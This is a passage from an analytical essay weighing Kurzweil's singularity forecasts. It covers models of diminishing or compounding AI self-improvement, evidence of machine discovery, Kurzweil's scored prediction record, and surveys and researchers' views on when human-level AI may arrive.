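In mathematics, the equivalent would be to solve an open problem that nobody had solved earlier, but earlier solutions can be hard to find. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list did not know about, which is useful research assistance but not discovery.

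Even many new solutions to such problems would establish only part of what Kurzweil needs. They would show that machines can make original discoveries, but not that a machine can find the missing idea in a field where nobody can yet state the problem precisely, which is how Allen and Greaves saw the science of intelligence.

### New concepts

There is much less evidence that AI systems can produce new concepts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings relative to human ones. They also report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. But a highly rated idea may fail when tried, and Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in taste and execution when AI systems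 attempted whole projects. Choosing well between two next steps is also much easier than inventing a step that nobody has considered.

### When self-improvement fades

Machines that can do research might still not produce an accelerating series of better machines. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, illustrates this with an example in which building a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². A team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI designs a successor, which designs another, and each generation gets the same amount of time. The team's success fixes the constant, so a designer of intelligence I can build an AI of intelligence

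2√I

The second AI therefore has an intelligence of 2.83, a gain of 41 percent over the first. The third reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 percent, and the fourth reaches 3.67, a gain of 9 percent. The series approaches 4 but never passes it, so self-improvement at most doubles the intelligence of the first AI.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's original version, in which the first AI builds a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". That figure comes from dividing √2, or 1.41, by 2. It leaves out the constant, without which a team of intelligence 1 could not have built an AI of intelligence 2. Naam has since corrected the gains to 40 and 19 percent, which is right apart from rounding.

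The conclusion depends heavily on the exponent. If the effort is proportional to N^p, the series approaches 2^(p/(p − 1)).

| Exponent p | Highest intelligence, with the original team at 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.25 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that the process runs away only if the difficulty rises linearly, and nobody has measured the exponent that describes how difficulty scales. But even a process that levels off at 2,048 times the intelligence of a whole research team would meet most definitions of superhuman AI.

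The ceiling also comes from making each generation start again from nothing within a fixed time. Suppose instead that every designer builds on the work already done. Let W be the total work so far and choose units in which I = √W. Since work accumulates at a rate equal to the designer's intelligence,

dW/dt = √W

and I grows in a straight line without any ceiling. There is still no explosion, but intelligence can rise as far as the available time allows.

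Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. This feedback helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that progress need not accelerate when machines help build better machines. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because Intel could not copy its best engineers whenever it bought more chips.

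In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses research data to argue that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where each fish takes longer to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad sees no reason why the search for better AI should be an exception.

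Thorstad also stresses how long the growth would have to last. If intelligence doubled every two years, reaching a thousand times the starting level would take twenty years. Over the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates, the same pace gives a factor of 256. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a 1960 hyperbolic model, world population reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and Thorstad argues that anyone who expects AI to sustain such growth through many orders of magnitude needs very strong evidence.

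That demand is fair, and it defeats any claim that an explosion must follow once machines can design machines, though slower progress remains possible. Thorstad's evidence concerns how much a fixed amount of research achieves. He acknowledges that machines might increase the amount of research, so the outcome depends on whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of making progress.

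### The case for compounding

Gwern criticizes the use of complexity theory, which studies how the computation a problem needs grows with its size, to argue that AI will stay weak. Useful answers rarely require exact solutions to the worst cases. Naam's example of a limit comes from chemistry, where exact simulations become impossible for more than a few electrons, but AlphaFold predicted protein shapes without exactly simulating how proteins fold. Similarly, finding the shortest route through 1.9 million cities by trying every order is impossible, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

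Gwern's second objection is that Naam assumes fixed resources. A capable AI could delay the point at which its gains run out by using more computers, writing faster programs or working with many copies of itself. Small advantages can also have large effects when an agent uses them repeatedly. These arguments show that diminishing returns need not keep AI close to human level, but not that progress would accelerate, since they give no growth rate.

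Cunningham and colleagues set out a condition that data could test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI keeps speeding up progress while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is

G = r × u × c

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 percent increase in research effort. The second factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c converts better algorithms into points on that index. Acceleration sustains itself if G is greater than 1.

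The value of r measures Thorstad's diminishing returns. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put it at about 5 for chips but only about 1/3 for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing and the index, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 index points. The threshold for u is then 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each extra point.

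To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point, which gives a G of 0.56. The loop therefore would not sustain itself, even on a figure that they think is very likely too high.

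A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. Let n be the growth rate of research effort from people and computing, and g the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. With r equal to 1 and the computing used for training held constant,

g = n + Gg, so g = n / (1 − G)

If G is 0.56, algorithms eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. The company has to keep adding people or computing. If it stops (n = 0), growth slows toward zero. As G approaches 1, small changes in it have very large effects.

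The estimate is too uncertain to tell which side of the threshold the loop is on. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. On the other hand, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 if research effort still only tripled.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Loop strength if they improve 10-fold a year |
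|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Five of the six combinations are below 1. The exception combines the highest productivity gain with the faster rate of algorithmic progress. It probably overstates the loop for another reason too, because research effort has recently grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" in their summary of the work.

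The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the value of the next one. Revenue could add a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. That loop fits Kurzweil's 2045 calculation better than a sudden leap in design would, because the calculation depends on total machine computation.

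Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and better algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Some improvements are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, better code can at most double its speed. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

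Whitfill and Cunningham also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities needed for most other work. AI might improve quickly on problems with quick, clear tests while its judgement and ability to learn in unfamiliar settings improve slowly. In that case, research at Anthropic or OpenAI could accelerate without bringing AI that is superhuman at all cognitive work much closer. But a narrow system might also find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could lead to broad progress. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

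### What a machine breakthrough would look like

Faster progress would not by itself show that machines can make the kind of breakthrough Allen and Greaves had in mind, because it could come from quicker programming and more experiments within an existing method. The dispute is over whether machines can produce concepts that routine refinement of existing methods would not. The best evidence that they can would be a concept that people then use to solve problems other than the one the machine was working on.

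A company that claims its AI system made a discovery could make the claim much easier to judge by keeping complete records. These would show who chose the question, what unpublished findings people supplied and when the decisive idea appeared. They would also need to include the failed attempts, because if a system proposes ten thousand ideas and experts pick out one that works, the experts may have contributed the judgement that made it a discovery.

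A hindcast would be a more controlled test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before mid-2017 and ask it for a better way to process language. If it described something like the transformer and confirmed the advantage in a small experiment, it would have reproduced a real breakthrough. The researchers would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data and their hints. They would also need several cases from different fields, because a single success could be luck. Even then, they would have chosen the fields knowing that there was a discovery to find.

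AI research may provide the clearest case, because others can measure the result. Suppose an AI system proposes a successor to the transformer without human direction. Independent laboratories could train both designs at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they compared transformers with LSTMs. If the new design's advantage kept growing with scale, the AI system would have made a breakthrough comparable to the transformer's introduction in 2017.

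## Forecasters' records and expert opinion

Until somebody runs tests like these, anyone who puts a date on the missing breakthroughs relies at least partly on judgement. One way to decide whose judgement to trust is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. This is easier with Kurzweil than with most forecasters because he has published dated predictions since the 1980s.

### Kurzweil's score and other people's

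In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own predictions for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected them to come true within a year or two. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent. Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that others often repeat this figure.

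In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, rated them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 judges. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

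| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's allowance for near misses explains little of the gap. If he had not counted those 12 predictions as correct, his score would still be 78 percent. Armstrong was also lenient about timing, since he asked the judges whether each statement was true by 2011.

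Most of the difference probably comes from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, partly because people wore iPods on their blouses and a company sold a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked as essentially correct his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, after counting the printer on the desk and noting that one device can contain several processor cores. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* similarly criticizes his 2005 remark that computers would "disappear" by 2010, because he could defend it as technically correct.

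Armstrong, by contrast, told the volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to count a prediction as true only if somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. So many of the statements depend on words like "common" and "typical" that a generous judge and a strict one can easily end up 40 points apart. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points even though they had nearly the same instructions.

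The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives 50 percent if the halves are counted separately but would be a failure if they are counted as one prediction. Another reviewer, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent.

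Many of the statements stand or fall together as well. Five of the statements about 2019 got a plain "false" from every judge who rated them, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. If the 105 statements had an average correlation of 0.1, they would contain about as much information as

105 / (1 + 104 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent ones, and the score of 24 percent would have a typical error of about 14 points. The correlation is only illustrative, but it shows why nobody should read much into a difference of ten points.

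An accuracy percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu credits one forecaster with 100 percent accuracy, mostly from taking the other side of bad bets and making very conservative predictions. Kurzweil's predictions were much bolder, and Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance. But nobody knows what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got in 1999. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested using a 1998 book of predictions by a man who claimed psychic powers as a control group. Other technologists' forecasts from the same year as Kurzweil's would be a better control. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the predictions he felt surest about came true more often.

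The kinds of prediction Kurzweil got right matter more for 2045 than the total number he got right. Another reader, commenting as 2020 began, thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Chips were still made of silicon, not the carbon nanotubes he expected. But speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary use, most of them within the previous few years, and neural networks were in wide use, as he had predicted. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extending the methods of the time. If that is right, Kurzweil correctly forecast some software abilities before the necessary methods existed, which Allen and Greaves thought he could not do reliably. However, this is one reader's impression, and Kurzweil had originally expected translating telephones to be in common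 use by 2009.

Some readers concluded that Kurzweil's predictions are right but his dates are too early. If his dates are simply ten years early, human-level AI comes in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, comes in 2059, and the singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, comes in 2085. The two corrections fit his record about equally well, but they differ by 20 years for human-level AI and 30 years for the singularity.

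Kurzweil will face a stricter test in 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by that year. To pass, it must convince human judges in conversation that it is a person, under rules the two men negotiated in detail. In a film that Kurzweil made about the singularity, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", since Kapor implied that he was off by centuries. This is a reasonable way to compare the two men's world views, but it is too forgiving as a way to score dates, because it lets a forecaster decide after seeing the result how much error to allow.

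### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil is one of many people who have predicted a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The dates were scattered across the whole century, and forecasts were often fifty years apart. Most of the forecasters must therefore have been badly wrong, whatever the right date is.

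Armstrong and Sotala had expected this, because psychologists who study expertise have found that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, especially when they can break the problem into parts. People who forecast human-level AI make only a few such predictions in a career, about a machine that has never existed, and may not live to learn whether they were right. The paper does credit Kurzweil as one of the minority who used a model or made interim predictions that others could check.

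Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished forecasters who expect AI to come from "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from those who think it needs new insights. People can predict grind fairly well. Video game publishers, for example, often announce release dates that are too early, but they are seldom wrong by decades. Insights are harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely try to say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, although they at least know what the conjecture is. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that forecasters can validly infer a date for AI from computing power only if they have first shown that no new insight is needed, and they found that many had skipped this step. Allen and Greaves had made much the same point in the 2011 dispute.

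The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' forecasts looked just like those of amateurs, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently separated experts from amateurs using a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

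Armstrong also sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away and 8 percent put it more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 percent, for futurists 47 and 20 percent, and for everyone else 13 and 50 percent. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career. The specialists may therefore be a biased sample, even if they know more than others.

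A test by Armstrong and Sotala gave little support to the popular explanation that forecasters give optimistic dates because they want AI to arrive in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, whose criticism Kurzweil answered in 2006, called this the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected end of the forecaster's life. Dates spread evenly over fifty years would produce about the same share by chance. Grace's correction does not affect this result because the test did not use the faulty column.

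Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029, roughly the age an American man of his generation could expect to reach, and 97 in 2045. He has written that he hopes technology will keep him alive, which gives him a motive to predict that it will arrive in time, but this does not make his forecast false.

The evidence was better for the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. About a third of all the predictions put it 16 to 25 years in the future. After the correction, 36 percent still fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasts in that range are near enough to interest people but too distant to be proved wrong soon. Kurzweil has avoided this habit by keeping the same date. In 1999 he expected a computer to pass the Turing test in 30 years, and that date is now three years away.

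AI researchers have made overconfident predictions since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes case studies of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil's 1999 book. The conference's organizers hoped that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the participants, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

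### When sceptics guessed too late

Sceptics have underestimated recent AI progress, despite the history of overly optimistic forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people who had excelled at predicting short-term political and economic events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. One unlikely event does not show that the 2.3 percent estimate was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests.

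The Institute's experts appear to be underestimating progress again. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert's forecasts are substantially too low. But benchmark scores have risen faster than performance in real work, so experts who underestimate benchmark scores may be more accurate about real work.

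In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later, and capability scores have risen steeply since. Marcus meant that larger networks would not become reliable reasoners without help from older, rule-based methods, and he thinks events have supported him. In July 2025 he argued that the newest models did well partly because they could write and run ordinary computer programs, which follow explicit rules. He has a point about the method, but few readers of that title in 2022 would have prepared for what AI could do by 2025.

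The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a more careful sceptic, published predictions on 1 January 2018 with dates running to 2050, and began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He did not say what it would be, only that somebody was probably already working on it. In his January 2024 scorecard, he judged that it had arrived in 2023 as large language models, and that the key paper, on the transformer, had appeared in 2017. So he had successfully dated a change of method without knowing what the new method would be. This is a single success with a five-year window, and a critic could object that language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

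Researchers have also failed to foresee what new methods would be like. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that five years earlier most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with sentences in plain English. The report also says that academic researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several periods in which AI failed to live up to its promises and lost support. This caution may lead them to predict dates that are too late.

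### What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Most surveys cover when human-level AI will arrive but not what it still needs, whereas the panel behind the AAAI report asked about methods. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and collected opinions from the wider community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. More than 60 percent also thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it works with explicit rules and concepts, as Marcus recommends.

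This is the clearest evidence that most researchers side with Allen and Greaves on the need for new ideas, but it does not show that they expect a long wait. A respondent who thinks AGI needs one more idea, which will probably come by 2030, would also answer "unlikely". The meaning of "scaling" is also unclear. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new in 2024, so respondents could have treated it as either a current approach or the next breakthrough.

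The sample has limits too. The survey had 475 participants, 67 percent of them from academia, which has much less access to the largest models than companies do. AAAI let participants choose which topics to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other AI systems with bodies. The report warns of self-selection in that group, and the same concern applies to the questions on AGI. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

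The surveys that ask for dates use very different definitions.

| Forecast | When made | What has to exist | Date | Asked about new ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | No, date only |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | October 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | No, date only |
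| AAAI survey | 2024 to 2025 | AGI | No date asked | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | No, date only |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | No, date only |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | No, date only |
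| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system that passes a harder list, including a robotic task | October 2032 | No, date only |
| AI Futures Project scenario | April 2025 | AI that programs better than the best people | 2027 | No, a scenario |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Expects them on time |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Expects them on time |

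Apart from the AAAI survey, Kurzweil's two forecasts and the scenario, the dates are medians. None of the surveys in the table included a question about the singularity, so their dates are best compared with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. That forecast is at least 18 years earlier than every survey median for human-level AI, and only the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, come close to it. His 2045 date is just before most of the survey medians. If human-level AI arrived in 2047 or 2050, the singularity as he defines it could not happen in 2045.

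The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is also more cautious than it looks. Its experts first gave a median chance of 80 percent that most members of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave 2050 on the assumption that this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the chance by 2045 is lower still. Combining two medians in this way is only approximate, since they may come from different people. The unconditional median must be some years after 2050. On the other hand, AI must outperform a very good professional in every such occupation, which is a demanding test. AI could transform most of the economy years before it became the better actuary, translator and trial lawyer all at once.

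AI Impacts found an even larger effect of wording when it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. At least one of the medians must therefore be far off, and perhaps few respondents had a settled view of either question. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the opinion of AI researchers should also mention 2116.

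The forecast dates have also moved earlier. When AI Impacts asked about tasks, the median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The last shift, of thirteen years, happened in little more than a year, and ChatGPT was released between those two surveys. Forecasters who use evidence well should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. Repeated moves in the same direction suggest that the first forecasts were too cautious, although two moves are too few to prove it.

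The 2022 survey is the closest to Kurzweil's claim about what happens after human-level AI. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions after reaching human level. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between his two dates, so the researchers' view of this step is not very far from his, and they differ mainly about when it can begin.

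The platforms and scenario writers give earlier dates partly because their milestones are less demanding. A system can satisfy Metaculus's easier question by passing a conversation test, two written tests and a video game test. The harder question adds a longer conversation test, difficult programming problems and the assembly of a model car, but still leaves out most jobs. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes the best programmers in 2027 and superhuman AI follows within about a year. The group presented the 2027 scenario as plausible, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo put his own date at around 2030. The group relies heavily on METR's time horizons, so its forecast is another trend extrapolation and lends Kurzweil little independent support.

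### What researchers think is missing

Individual researchers have been more specific than the surveys about which ideas AI still needs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. The same month, Marcus rejected the suggestion that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Both men think human-level AI requires a different kind of system, and that existing models might contribute only part of it.

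Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, expects current methods to keep improving but not to learn as well as people do. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. His main concern is generalization, because a model can do extremely well on tests and still repeat a simple mistake in ordinary use, and it needs far more examples to learn than a person does. He still expected a system that learns as well as people, and then surpasses them, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

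Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the transformer, though scaling might possibly be enough. A month later he gave AGI about an even chance by the end of the decade. Those odds are close to what the rough rate of past changes of method implies. At one change every 3.75 years, the chance of at least one more from 2026 through 2030 is 74 percent, and the chance of at least two is 38 percent. By 2045 the chance of at least two is about 96 percent. The agreement may well be a coincidence, since the rate comes from four changes chosen in hindsight.

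Other company leaders doubt that any such breakthrough is necessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In February 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than computing power, plenty of good and varied data, long training and a goal that can be scaled up. He was about 90 percent confident that AI would reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He thought the ability to keep learning on the job, which many critics consider essential, might be unnecessary or might be achieved through ordinary research within a year or two.

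All of these people know the technology well, and most have a stake in the answer. Altman and Amodei raise money to scale up present methods, while LeCun and Sutskever have each founded a company to develop alternatives. Their views on methods are also a weaker guide to their dates than one might expect. Sutskever thinks a fundamental idea is missing, yet his range ends by 2045. The median respondent to AI Impacts' question about tasks, which did not ask whether anything was missing, gave a later date.
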